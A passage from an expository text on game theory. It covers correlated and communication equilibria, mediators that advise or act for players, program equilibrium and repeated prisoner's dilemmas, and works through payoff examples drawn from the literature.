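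If both players see all the advice, each combination the mediator recommends has to be a Nash equilibrium. Public advice can therefore only produce averages of Nash equilibria, which give a total payoff of at most 6 in this game. To do better, the players need a mediator who keeps each player's advice secret from the other and cannot be bribed, which is why *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* describes the risk of manipulation as the main drawback of correlated equilibrium.

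Advice can also come too early. Forges and Ray describe an example of Myerson's in which player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 3, or go in. If player 1 goes in, they must coordinate on one of two outcomes, worth (7, 2) and (2, 7), or they get nothing. Choosing between these outcomes with a fair coin would give each player an average of 4.5. But if they toss the coin before player 1 decides and it favors player 2, player 1 stays out to get 3 instead of 2. They have to toss it after player 1 has gone in, when neither can do better than follow it.

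### The prisoner's dilemma, and other games beyond advice

Suppose a mediator sometimes advises Row to cooperate in the standard prisoner's dilemma. Defecting raises Row's payoff by 1 whatever Column does, so Row will disobey regardless of what the advice reveals about Column. The same is true for Column, so the mediator can never recommend cooperation in a correlated equilibrium, and mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium.

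The proof works for any strictly dominated action in any game. If bᵢ does better than aᵢ against everything the others might do, every bracket in the obedience constraint for aᵢ and bᵢ is negative. The sum is then negative unless the mediator recommends aᵢ with probability zero. When the dominating strategy is mixed, the same argument applies to a weighted average of several constraints. One can also repeat the argument: once the mediator can no longer recommend some action to Column, it also can't recommend any action to Row that is strictly dominated in the smaller game.

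The argument holds however clever or secret the advice is. In Narahari's variant, a shared coin decides who defects, but this works only under a contract, because the player told to cooperate would rather defect.

Advice can improve an inefficient result when the players' problem is coordination. In a stag hunt, the good outcome is already an equilibrium, and a public recommendation to hunt stag can give the hunters the confidence they lack. In chicken, a public coin flip to decide who swerves prevents crashes. Private advice can improve on the coin only if the drivers' total payoff is higher when both swerve than when only one does, that is, if 2R > T + S. In the chicken table with payoffs of 2, 1, 3 and 0, these totals are equal, so no advice can do better than the coin.

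Even in these games, the mediator cannot make the good result the only equilibrium. If the hunters expect each other to ignore the advice and hunt hare, both will hunt hare, because that is the best choice for each of them. Forges and Ray cite work by Kar, Ray and Serrano on the difficulty of ruling out unwanted equilibria.

Advice cannot improve on Nash equilibrium in several important classes of games. One is two-player zero-sum games, which have no inefficiency to remove. Another is markets where a few firms choose how much to produce, with linear demand and constant unit costs. The firms would all earn more if they all produced less, but Liu proved in 1996 that the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium, and Neyman extended the result to a large family of games in 1997. Advice can still help in some games with a single Nash equilibrium, since Moulin and Vial found one where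 the equilibrium is mixed and advice makes both players better off.

### When players also have secrets

If players have private information, the mediator can also ask them to report it and base its advice on their reports. Players must then be willing to report truthfully as well as to follow the advice.

*An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) discusses a case from one of Myerson's handbook chapters. A sender knows whether the state of the world is A or B, which are equally likely. A receiver, who does not know, chooses X, Y or Z. The payoffs, with the sender's first, are:

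| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State A** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **State B** | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

If the sender were honest, the receiver would choose X in state A and Z in state B. But in state B the sender would get 1 instead of 0 by claiming that the state is A. The receiver therefore ignores the messages and chooses the safe action, Y, which gives the sender an average payoff of 1 and the receiver an average payoff of 2.

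Now suppose the sender's only means of communication is a pigeon that has an even chance of being shot down. The sender releases it in state A and keeps it at home in state B. If it arrives, the receiver knows that the state is A and chooses X. If it doesn't, the state is B with probability 2/3, and Y is still a best choice, with an expected payoff of 2. The sender has no reason to mislead the receiver in state B, because keeping the pigeon at home gives the sender 2 and releasing it gives only 1.5 on average. The average payoffs rise to 1.5 for the sender and 2.25 for the receiver.

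A mediator can replace the pigeon and help both players by withholding some of the information reported to it. It recommends X or Y with equal probability after a report of A, and Y after a report of B.

Myerson and Françoise Forges developed the general theory in the 1980s. A communication equilibrium is a plan for turning players' reports into private recommendations, under which each player does best to report truthfully and follow the recommendation if the others do too. The plan has to deter lying and disobeying in combination as well as separately, because a player might lie in order to profit from disobeying the advice that follows. By a result called the revelation principle, players can achieve with such a plan whatever they can achieve in a Nash equilibrium with any system of messages.

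Some communication equilibria fail if players must also act rationally after events that should never happen. *Sequential Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Communication* (Gerardi and Myerson, 2005) shows that this can occur when certain combinations of private information are impossible.

### Replacing the mediator with conversation

A trustworthy mediator may be hard to find, and the players can't simply replace one with a machine, because whoever programs it can rig it. In *Correlated Equilibria and Communication in Games*, Forges treats correlated equilibrium as the appropriate concept for players who can communicate before they play. Whether they can do without a mediator depends mostly on the number of players.

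Two players can produce a fair coin toss by talking. Each privately tosses a coin, and they announce the results at the same moment. If the results match, Row drives on, and otherwise Column does. As long as one of them announces a fair toss, the other cannot shift the odds by lying. But when two people talk only to each other, each hears everything the other says, so their conversation works like public advice. They can reach averages of Nash equilibria, such as the one worth 3 to each player in Myerson's game, but not the 10/3 each that requires private advice.

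To get past this limit, they need some outside help, though it can be very simple. Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, replace the adviser with a machine that takes in private messages and makes one public announcement by a fixed rule. For Myerson's game, each driver secretly enters 1, 2 or 3, chosen at random, and the machine announces the letter in the matching cell:

| | Column enters 1 | Column enters 2 | Column enters 3 |
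|---|---|---|---|
| **Row enters 1** | A | A | B |
| **Row enters 2** | A | C | C |
| **Row enters 3** | B | C | B |

Each driver looks along the row or column for the number they entered, and swerves if the announced letter appears there twice or drives on if it appears once. Both swerve in three of the nine cells, only Row drives on in three, and only Column drives on in the other three, so they never crash. Suppose Row entered 1 and hears A. Column must have entered 1 or 2, and so is equally likely to swerve or drive on, as under the mediator's private advice. Entering one number more often gains nothing against an opponent who picks at random. Anyone can inspect the table beforehand, so the players only have to trust the machine to keep their numbers secret. The method extends to any number of players and any correlated equilibrium whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers.

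Two players may also do without a mediator if neither can solve very hard computational problems. Gerardi (2000), in *Unmediated Communication in Games with Complete and Incomplete Information*, credits this result to Urbano and Vila. When the players have private information, Forges and Vida (2013), in *Implementation of communication equilibria by correlated cheap talk*, show that two players can reproduce essentially every communication equilibrium by talking directly, but only if they receive correlated signals before they talk.

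With more players, people can pass on information that they don't understand. In Gerardi's example, three players want to pick one of three plans at random so that player 3 learns only their own action. Player 2 picks a plan x, and player 1 secretly picks two reorderings of the list of plans, σ and α. The players will use the plan σ(x), which nobody knows. Player 1 tells player 2 the combined reordering ασ, and player 2 applies it to x and passes the result to player 3. Player 1 then gives player 3 a key that turns this result into player 3's action and reveals nothing else about the plan.

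The weak point is that player 2 can pass on a false result. Four solutions differ in how they deal with such lies:

- Imre Bárány, in 1992, had two players send every message to a third. If the two versions differ, the receiver calls for a public check of the record, and the others hold the liar to their security level. This requires at least four players and a record that they can verify. Forges extended the method to private information in 1990. The trouble is that punishing the liar may hurt the punishers, and a receiver who spots a lie may prefer to keep quiet.
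- Ben-Porath (1998), in *Correlation Without Mediation*, makes the threats credible by using Nash equilibria as punishments. Each player must therefore expect more from the plan than from their worst Nash equilibrium. Gerardi reports that a later version works with three or more players.
- Gerardi has three players send every message to a fourth, who believes the majority. A lone liar changes nothing, so no punishment is necessary, but the method requires at least five players.
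- Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, achieve the same with four. The players hold several versions of the conversation at once, including one for each player in which that player sends nothing. If they cannot find a version free of conflicting messages, they work out who lied and use the version in which the liar was silent.

Heller, Solan and Tomala (2012) proved that three players are enough if everyone has the same information at every point in the game. All these methods also assume that liars act alone. Two of Gerardi's three senders could mislead the receiver if they worked together.

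### Whether people follow advice

Forges and Ray review the laboratory evidence, most of which comes from chicken and similar games. In experiments by Cason and Sharma (2007) and Duffy and Feltovich (2010), subjects received recommendations drawn from an announced correlated strategy. Forges and Ray conclude that the evidence supports correlated equilibrium, because subjects followed advice when it satisfied the obedience constraints and learned to ignore it when it did not. In Duffy and Feltovich's game of chicken, subjects followed about 75% of the good recommendations and 53% of the bad ones.

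That verdict is a little generous, because if each player follows good advice 75% of the time, independently of the other, both follow it only 56% of the time. Cason and Sharma found that subjects were reluctant to follow some of the mediator's private recommendations when they played against other people. They followed the same advice when they played against computer programs that always obeyed, even when another person received the program's earnings. Doubt about whether the other player would obey was therefore a bigger obstacle than any concern about who got the money. The theory assumes that players have no such doubts, since each player's reason to obey depends on the others obeying too.

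Other experiments found that factors outside the obedience constraints also affect how subjects respond to recommendations. Bone and colleagues chose payoffs so that a subject gained exactly 3 by obeying either recommendation, yet subjects obeyed 75% of recommendations to take the accommodating action and 65% of recommendations to take the aggressive one. Anbarci and colleagues found that subjects were less likely to follow advice that led to very unequal payoffs. Duffy, Lai and Lim found that subjects coordinated better when recommendations named the actions than when they used a code whose meaning subjects had to settle among themselves.

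Players can also correlate their play by talking to each other, without a mediator. Moreno and Wooders let three subjects exchange private or public text messages before a matching game in which two of them had identical interests. The results fitted a correlated equilibrium and ruled out Nash equilibrium, in which players randomize independently.

### Why talk raises cooperation anyway

Non-binding talk often produces cooperation in laboratory prisoner's dilemmas, although in theory it cannot. David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of experiments from 1958 to 1992 and Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis both found that communication substantially increases cooperation in social dilemmas, where each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate. Balliet found a larger effect for face-to-face discussion than for written messages.

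These findings are consistent with the proof, because the proof is about the players' true payoffs and experimenters control only the money. They show that talk changes something the payoff table leaves out, and there are several candidates for what that is.

Talk can't increase cooperation mainly by helping subjects understand the game, because a subject who understands the payoffs better should see more clearly that defection pays. Talk may make subjects notice how much they could gain together, but that gives a player who cares only about money no reason to cooperate.

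A better explanation is that people feel guilty about breaking promises. Suppose that, after talking, a subject would feel guilt worth g dollars for defecting against a partner who cooperates, and none for defecting against a defector. If the subject expects the partner to cooperate with probability q, cooperating on the standard table is worth 2q and defecting is worth 1 + 2q − gq. Cooperating is better when gq is more than 1. With g equal to 2, the subject cooperates if the partner is more than 50% likely to do so. The guilt turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, so talking helps by reassuring each player that the other will cooperate.

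On this account, talk creates the guilt and also makes each player more confident in the other. The advantage of face-to-face discussion over written messages is consistent with both effects. Even when the promise is the same, people may feel worse about betraying someone they have met, and may find it easier to judge whether that person is sincere. The meta-analyses cannot separate these effects, or distinguish guilt about a broken promise from a general concern for the other player that conversation has strengthened.

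The explanation predicts that talk will stop working in the variant where a lone defector gets 6. There, a subject who is certain that the partner will cooperate still gains 4 by defecting. Guilt worth 2 is enough to sustain cooperation on the standard table, but in this variant it leaves defection dominant, so no amount of reassurance will help.

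## Mediators who act for the players, and conditional commitments

An adviser cannot get anyone to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is told to cooperate gains by ignoring the advice. A mediator that acts for the players avoids this problem by making the move itself. In the version that Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2006, the mediator announces in advance how it will play for every possible group of players who delegate to it. Each player then either delegates or plays alone, and the mediator has no power over those who play alone.

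### Delegating in the prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the mediator cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. The standard table becomes:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **Row delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

This table has the same form as the one for signing a contract, so it is an equilibrium for both players to delegate, and mutual defection remains one too. But people who sign a contract still choose their own actions, so someone has to watch them and penalize a breach, whereas players who delegate let the mediator act for them. For example, Bill and Rose, who each prefer the other's cap, could leave their caps with a shopkeeper. The shopkeeper swaps the caps if both arrive and returns a lone cap to its owner,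 so no court has to find out who broke a promise.

Tennenholtz's *Game-Theoretic Recommendations* gives brokers and routers in communication networks as examples of such mediators. But players cannot hand over every action. He notes that members of Israel's parliament may not let a mediator vote for them, and could at most commit to voting as its algorithm directs. That commitment would again need enforcement.

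A mediator with some money can also remove the bad equilibrium. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz, in *Group Dominant Strategies*, study mediators who can both play for people and promise them payments. On the standard table, the mediator only needs to promise 0.1 to any player who delegates alone. Delegating then yields 3.1 against a cooperator, 1.1 against a defector and 2 against another delegator, while defecting yields 3, 1 and 1. Delegating is now strictly dominant, so both players delegate and the mediator pays nothing, as long as the players believe it would pay.

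### Groups that leave together

In a strong mediated equilibrium, no group of players can make all its members better off by leaving the mediator and playing differently. Delegating in the standard prisoner's dilemma is a strong mediated equilibrium, since the two players cannot both get more than 2. In the variant where a lone defector gets 6, delegating to a mediator who always cooperates for both would not be, because the players could leave together and toss a coin to decide who defects, for an average of 3 each. It would be if the mediator tossed the coin for them.

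The test is strict because it assumes that a group that leaves will carry out its joint plan. In the variant, the player who lost the toss would still want to defect. So an arrangement that fails the test may still be stable among players who can't trust one another.

Tennenholtz reports that in symmetric games, where the players are interchangeable, a mediator can achieve the highest total payoff in a way that no group of up to k players wants to leave, if k! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k) divides the number of players. This guarantee always covers single players. It covers pairs if the number of players is even, and groups of up to three if the number is a multiple of six. In a symmetric game among the 120 members of Israel's parliament, it would cover groups of up to five, because 120 is 5!. If k! does not divide the number of players, such an arrangement may or may not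 exist.

The other result covers groups of every size but requires the game to be "balanced". This means that the players can divide the total payoff so that no group could make all its members better off by acting alone.

Voting shows why a mediator may be unable to deter a large group from leaving. *Mediators and Truthful Voting* (Peleg and Procaccia, 2020) describes five voters who choose among four options, where the option with the most first places wins. Two voters put option a first, and the other three each have a different favorite but all put a last. If everyone votes honestly, a wins with two votes. A mediator can deter any single voter from leaving by having the other four vote for that voter's least favorite option. But if the three who dislike a agree on b, they have a majority, and the mediator cannot punish them with the two remaining votes.

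A fixed rule lets the mediator carry out threats that the players themselves would abandon. In another of Peleg and Procaccia's examples, three voters rank five options, which get 4 points for a first place, 3 for a second and so on. Honest votes give b 9 points and a 8. Voter 1 prefers a, and can make it win by swapping b with e, which all three voters like least. If the other two voters then put e first, e wins. They would not vote this way voluntarily, but a mediator whose rule requires it will cast those votes for them, provided that they can't withdraw their votes in time.

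Mediators cannot do everything a central authority could, because each player can refuse to delegate. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues, in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*, place the power of mediated equilibria between that of correlated equilibria and that of full central control. In Geffner and colleagues' example, the outcome with the highest total payoff gives Row 10 and Column −3. Column can guarantee at least −2 by playing alone, so Column would never delegate to a mediator who always chose that outcome.

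### What the mediator can see

In the prisoner's dilemma, the mediator only has to know which players have delegated to it. Peleg and Procaccia call a mediator "simple" if it has only this information and "informed" if it also knows the actions of the players who did not delegate. In other games, an informed mediator can do more because it can choose a different punishment for each of those actions, while a simple mediator needs one punishment that works against all of them.

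Suppose two people each go to place A or place B, and each gets 1 if they meet and 0 if they don't. If one of them doesn't use the mediator, the harshest thing a simple mediator can do when playing for the other is pick a place at random, which gives the outsider 1/2 on average. An informed mediator can always go to the place the outsider didn't choose, which gives the outsider 0, so it can support arrangements that give a player less than 1/2.

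The mediator can also use the information to help the players. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz have the mediator send both players to A if both delegate. If only one delegates, the mediator sends that player wherever the other went. Delegating is then a best choice whatever the other player does. In the general version of this property, which they call an equilibrium in group dominant strategies, no group has a joint alternative that is better for all its members, whatever everyone else does. In two-player games, a simple mediator can achieve this only if each player already has a weakly dominant strategy, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

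Even an informed mediator cannot achieve it in chicken. In the first chicken table, driving on alone gives a player 3, and swerving together gives each player 2. If Row drives on without using the mediator, the mediator has to swerve for Column, because swerving is better for Column than crashing. Either player can therefore be sure of 3 by not using the mediator, but no outcome gives both players 3.

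A simple mediator is enough in chicken if the players require only an ordinary equilibrium. It swerves for both drivers if both delegate, and drives on for a driver who delegates alone. A driver who doesn't delegate when the other does can then get at most 1, by swerving, so both prefer to delegate and get 2. This works because the mediator is committed to driving on even if the other driver does too and they crash.

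An informed mediator has to see the outsiders' moves before making its own. A network router can do this because everyone's messages pass through it, and Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz call such mediators routing mediators. Their paper *Routing Mediators* compares mediators with different information and finds a natural class that can sustain fair and efficient outcomes in a very wide range of games, even when groups of players leave together. One such result covers every game in which all players have the same options and those who choose the same option get the same payoff.

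### "I will cooperate if you will"

The players might not need a mediator if each could make a commitment that depends on the other's, but such commitments can be circular. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. In the prisoner's dilemma, if both players commit to matching the other's action, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are each consistent with their commitments. If one commits to matching and the other to doing the opposite, no pair of actions is consistent with both commitments.

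Kalai and colleagues avoid the circle by making each commitment depend on the other player's commitment instead of on the resulting action. Each player chooses a "device", which specifies one action for every device the other player might choose. Any pair of devices therefore determines exactly one pair of actions. The shops' problem disappears if each promises to charge $50 less than the price printed in the other's advertisement. Both printed prices are $500, so both shops charge $450.

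Their version of the prisoner's dilemma is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates if the other spouse has also hired a flexible lawyer, and is aggressive otherwise. Both lawyers are hired before anyone acts and know each other's types, so a flexible lawyer can respond to the other spouse's choice. With the standard payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer has the same results as delegating to the mediator. It is weakly dominant, and if both spouses do it, each gets 2.

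Devices are voluntary if players can also choose an action directly, and the other player's device cannot detect which one. Every two-player game with finitely many actions has a single set of voluntary devices whose equilibria produce every feasible pair of payoffs that gives both players at least their security levels. These are the same payoffs that two players can reach with binding contracts.

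In the proof, each player submits a correlated strategy, a fallback action, and a number between 0 and 1. If both submit the same correlated strategy, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole part, and use the result to draw a pair of actions from that strategy. If the strategies differ, each player takes their fallback action.

Suppose that, in the variant where a lone defector gets 6, both players name the strategy of letting a fair coin toss decide who defects. Each submits a number, and the result is the sum without its whole-number part. Row defects if the result is below 0.5, and Column defects otherwise. If Row submits 0.7 and Column submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3 and the result is 0.3, so Row defects and Column cooperates. Neither player can bias the draw as long as the other picks a number at random. Each player gets 3 on average. If one player names a different strategy, the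 other falls back to defecting, so the player who deviated gets at most 1.

In games where the best punishment is random, players draw their fallback actions privately before submitting them. The devices cannot condition on the other player's fallback action, so a player who deviates cannot avoid the punishment.

Devices can also pass on information. In another of Kalai and colleagues' examples, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and it takes two people to dig it up. One player lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. They cannot talk, and without devices they find the treasure at most two-thirds of the time. With devices, each player can choose between one that keeps them home and one that sends them to the other player's home if the other's device keeps that player there, and otherwise to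 the third place. If each player chooses the first device when the treasure is at their home and the second when it isn't, they always find it.

This theorem, like the one on contracts, does not determine which of the possible payoffs the players will reach. Kalai and colleagues think that players are fairly likely to coordinate if they can talk first.

### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz, in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), gives a concrete version of such a device. Each player submits a computer program that chooses an action, and each program can read the other's text. The idea rests on an observation of John von Neumann's that a program is both a list of instructions and a file that other programs can read. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players can submit this program:

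*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so this is an equilibrium. Comparing the two texts doesn't require running either program, so there is no circularity.

Tennenholtz proves that in any finite game, players can use programs like this to reach the payoffs of any combination of independent mixed strategies that gives everyone at least their security level. These programs achieve less than Kalai and colleagues' devices because they randomize separately. In the variant, two players with equal payoffs can get at most about 2.33 each this way, compared with 3 each from the shared draw.

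The program is also fragile. Two players who both want to cooperate must agree on every character of the text, because if one adds a single space, both programs defect, even though they otherwise behave identically. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, point out that the same problem affects any device that depends on exactly which device the other player uses.

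Later programs respond to what the other program does instead of how it is written. One type searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. Two such programs cooperate with each other even if their texts differ, provided they have enough time to find the proof. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Let the statement be "both programs cooperate". If it were provable, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so it would be true. This conditional follows from the programs' code, so the system can prove it, and by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both cooperate.

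Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler program in 2019. It cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's move. When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates it in turn, but the chain eventually ends because every step has a chance ε of stopping it. The last program in the chain cooperates, and all the others copy it.

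On the standard table, a player who cooperates with probability p against an opponent who cooperates with probability q gets 1 − p + 2q. Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability q = ε + (1 − ε)p, so its opponent gets 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p. If ε is less than 1/2, this is highest at p = 1, where it equals 2. Any program, whatever its code, is therefore a best response to Oesterheld's if it always cooperates with it. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program still cooperates with probability ε, so it gets 1 − ε on average instead of the 1 it would get by defecting. Robustness helps players who already want to cooperate, but two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium.

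DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this approach to players with secrets. In their example, one country does not know how strong another's army is, and may offer it too little to prevent a war. The stronger country could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but the inspectors would also discover a weak point that the first country could attack. It therefore refuses, and the countries fight. A program can prevent this war by disclosing information only to programs committed to the agreed settlement.

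With such programs, even the farmer and the rancher could make every worthwhile deal without outside money. This does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, because DiGiovanni and Clifton assume that players can prove what they know.

### Reading, locking and choosing the rule

All these arrangements depend on the players knowing each other's rules. If Column's lawyer cannot tell whether Row's is flexible, Row does better with a tough one. Imperfect recognition may still be good enough. Suppose that each program recognizes a true copy of itself with probability h, and mistakes a defecting program for a copy with probability e. On the standard table, against a player who submits the true copy, a player gets 1 + h by also submitting it and 1 + 2e by submitting the defecting program. Cooperation therefore survives only if h is more than twice e.

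A player must also be unable to change the rule once the other side has relied on it. If Row could replace a program after the comparison, or dismiss a lawyer just before the hearing, Row would gain 1 by defecting. Someone has to run the programs that the players submitted and make sure that the players take the actions the programs output. Tennenholtz accepts that the computer can be viewed as a mediator, so his players still rely on a third party. Its job is simpler, though, because it can run any programs and doesn't have to choose a rule for the players.

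A mediator that chooses its own rule can fail even if it aims to help the players. In *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) trained a mediator by trial and error alongside software agents that each learned to maximize their own payoff. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the agents almost always defected without the mediator. With it, they delegated their choice about 96% of the time, and the mediator learned to cooperate for them only when both had delegated.

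Mediation was harder with larger groups. In one of their games, each of three players can contribute 1 to a pool, which doubles and is then split equally among all three. Each gains 1 if all contribute. A "naive" mediator maximizes the total payoff of the players who delegate to it, so if only two delegate, it contributes for both. The third player then gains 4/3 by contributing nothing, more than the 1 from joining, while the two who delegated gain only 1/3 each. The same free-riding breaks up contracts when some players can stay out while the others sign.

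A better rule contributes for a pair only 75% of the time. The outsider's gain falls to 3/4 × 4/3 = 1, the same as from joining, so all three can delegate in equilibrium. Ivanov and colleagues trained a second mediator to find such rules by adding two constraints: delegating must pay at least as much as staying out, and outsiders must not profit from the others' cooperation. On a scale where 1 is the best possible result, the average payoffs in the one-shot game were:

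| | No mediator | Naive mediator | Constrained mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 agents | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| 10 agents | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 25 agents | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.82 |

Longer commitments also helped. In a repeated version with three agents, the naive mediator achieved 0.15 when agents could withdraw after every round and 0.96 when each delegation lasted ten rounds. The experimenters already knew the best outcomes of these small games, so the games test whether agents will delegate, but not whether a mediator can work out what to do in a complicated setting.

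A rule that serves the players may harm everyone else. Kalai and colleagues note that when competing shops all promise to match each other's prices, charging the monopoly price becomes a dominant strategy for each shop. This is efficient for the shops, but their customers pay higher prices.

Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* (2026), propose mediating earlier, when people choose which AI agents will act for them. In one example, two negotiators each choose between an expensive model and a cheap one, and the second can also add a tool that reports market prices. Both choose the cheap model and the second adds the tool, for payoffs of (3.90, 3.90). Both would do better with expensive models and no tool, for payoffs of (3.91, 4.23).

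Madmon and Tennenholtz's mediators restrict the options, offer payments, recommend choices or control information, but they do not play for anyone. If the platform bans the tool, both negotiators still choose cheap models, and the payoffs become (4.62, 3.85). The total rises from 7.80 to 8.47, but the second negotiator loses slightly and would not have agreed to the ban. A mediator that plays for the negotiators could get both to agree. It would choose expensive models without the tool if both delegated, and make the original equilibrium choice for anyone who delegated alone. A negotiator who stayed out would then get at most 3.90, less than either gets when both delegate.

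## Repeated play with punishment when moves are seen

To cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, players have so far needed a court to enforce their contract, a mediator to move for them or a computer to run their programs. Players who expect to meet again may not need an outsider, because each can punish a defection by defecting in later rounds. In the simplest case, the same players meet every round and see exactly what everyone did before. Noise and changing partners make punishment harder.

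### Average payoffs and the discount factor

In a repeated game, the same players play a stage game round after round. A strategy specifies an action for each round after every possible history of earlier moves. Even a five-round prisoner's dilemma gives each player more than two billion strategies, according to Rasmusen (2006) in *Reputation and Repeated Games*.

Payoffs that come later count for less. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1, a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now, a payoff in the round after that is worth δ² times as much, and so on. If a player gets u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, the average discounted payoff is

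(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ keeps the average on the same scale as the stage-game payoffs, so a player who gets 2 in every round has an average of 2. The average also equals (1 − δ) times this round's payoff plus δ times the average from the next round on, which makes it easy to compare a gain now with a loss later.

One can also read δ as the probability that play continues after each round. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which is two when δ is 1/2 and ten when δ is 0.9. Rasmusen stresses that this differs from a game that will end at some unknown date before round 100. In that game, fewer rounds can remain as round 100 approaches, whereas with a constant probability of continuing, the expected number of remaining rounds stays the same however long the players have played.

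### Permanent punishment

The grim strategy cooperates until someone defects and then defects forever. If both players use it, they cooperate in every round and get R. A player who defects gets T once and P in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

On the standard table, the threshold is (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 1/2. In the variant where a lone defector gets 6, it is 4/5. The threat is credible because, once both players defect regardless of what happens, neither can gain by cooperating. The strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

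The same reasoning applies to the four players who can each contribute M dollars to a public good. Each player gets 1.6M when all contribute, 2.2M if they are the only one who doesn't contribute, and M when nobody contributes. If one defection ends all contributions, everyone contributes as long as δ is at least 0.6/1.2, or 1/2. No contract is needed, so the problem of players refusing to sign does not arise.

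Permanent defection holds a defector to their security level, so no punishment can be harsher. No other strategies can therefore sustain steady cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at a lower δ. On the standard table, even occasional cooperation is impossible when δ is below 1/2. To see why, let V be the most by which the players' total average payoff can exceed 2 in any equilibrium. Cooperating costs a player 1 now and raises the total by 1. The player must expect to recover that cost later, so today's contribution to the total gain can't exceed the discounted gain from later rounds, which is at most δV. Adding the two parts gives V ≤ 2δV, so V must be zero if δ is below 1/2.

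If the players in the variant let a shared coin decide who defects in each round, they average 3 each, which is more than they get from steady cooperation. The loser of each toss is supposed to cooperate but is tempted to defect too. If any departure leads to permanent defection, the loser gets 3δ on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so δ only has to be at least 1/3 to remove the temptation. This makes the arrangement easier to sustain than steady cooperation.

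### Tit-for-tat

Tit-for-tat is more forgiving than the grim strategy. It cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Against it, Row can defect forever, which pays the same as defecting against the grim strategy. Row can also alternate between defecting and cooperating, which pays 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, for a discounted average of 3/(1 + δ). On the standard table, neither plan pays more than the 2 from cooperating if δ is at least 1/2, so tit-for-tat is a best response to itself at the same threshold as the grim strategy.

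Tit-for-tat's threat is less credible, however. Suppose Row defects once and then goes back to tit-for-tat. Column is supposed to defect in the next round while Row cooperates. Row then copies that defection, and the players take turns exploiting each other forever. Column gets 3/(1 + δ) this way but would get 2 by ignoring Row's defection, so Column prefers not to retaliate if δ is above 1/2. On the standard table, tit-for-tat is subgame-perfect only if δ is exactly 1/2.

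Tit-for-tat became famous through two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in 1980. In the first, 14 game theorists submitted strategies for a prisoner's dilemma of fixed length. The second had 62 entries, and after each round the game continued with probability 0.99654. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport had submitted, won both. But a strategy's tournament result depends on the other entries, and Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) point out in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that people may not use a strategy that does well.

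Axelrod also simulated a process in which successful strategies spread, and cooperation succeeded. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) attributed this success to the limited set of strategies, which left many cooperative equilibria and no pure equilibrium of defection. Nachbar's own simulations kept the finite game's equilibrium structure. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods in them, but exploitation eventually wiped out cooperation.

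### From Friedman's theorem to the folk theorem

The grim strategy works in many other games. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used it to prove that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs that are better for every player than some Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The players follow the plan that produces those payoffs until someone departs from it, and then play that equilibrium forever. Suppose the plan gives player i an average of v, the equilibrium gives y, and i can get at most b in any round. Departing from a steady plan gives i at most (1 − δ)b + δy. Since v is greater than y, this is less than v when δ is close enough to 1.

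Friedman's theorem covers only payoffs above those of a stage-game equilibrium, which can leave out many others. *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Farrell and Maskin, 1989) gives an example in which two firms with no costs face a price of 2 minus their total output. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm produces 2/3 and earns 4/9. Together they could earn 1 by producing a total of 1. Friedman's threat supports an equal split of that profit if δ is at least 9/17, but it can't support a split that gives either firm less than 4/9. Yet each firm's security level is zero, because its rival can produce enough to drive the price to zero.

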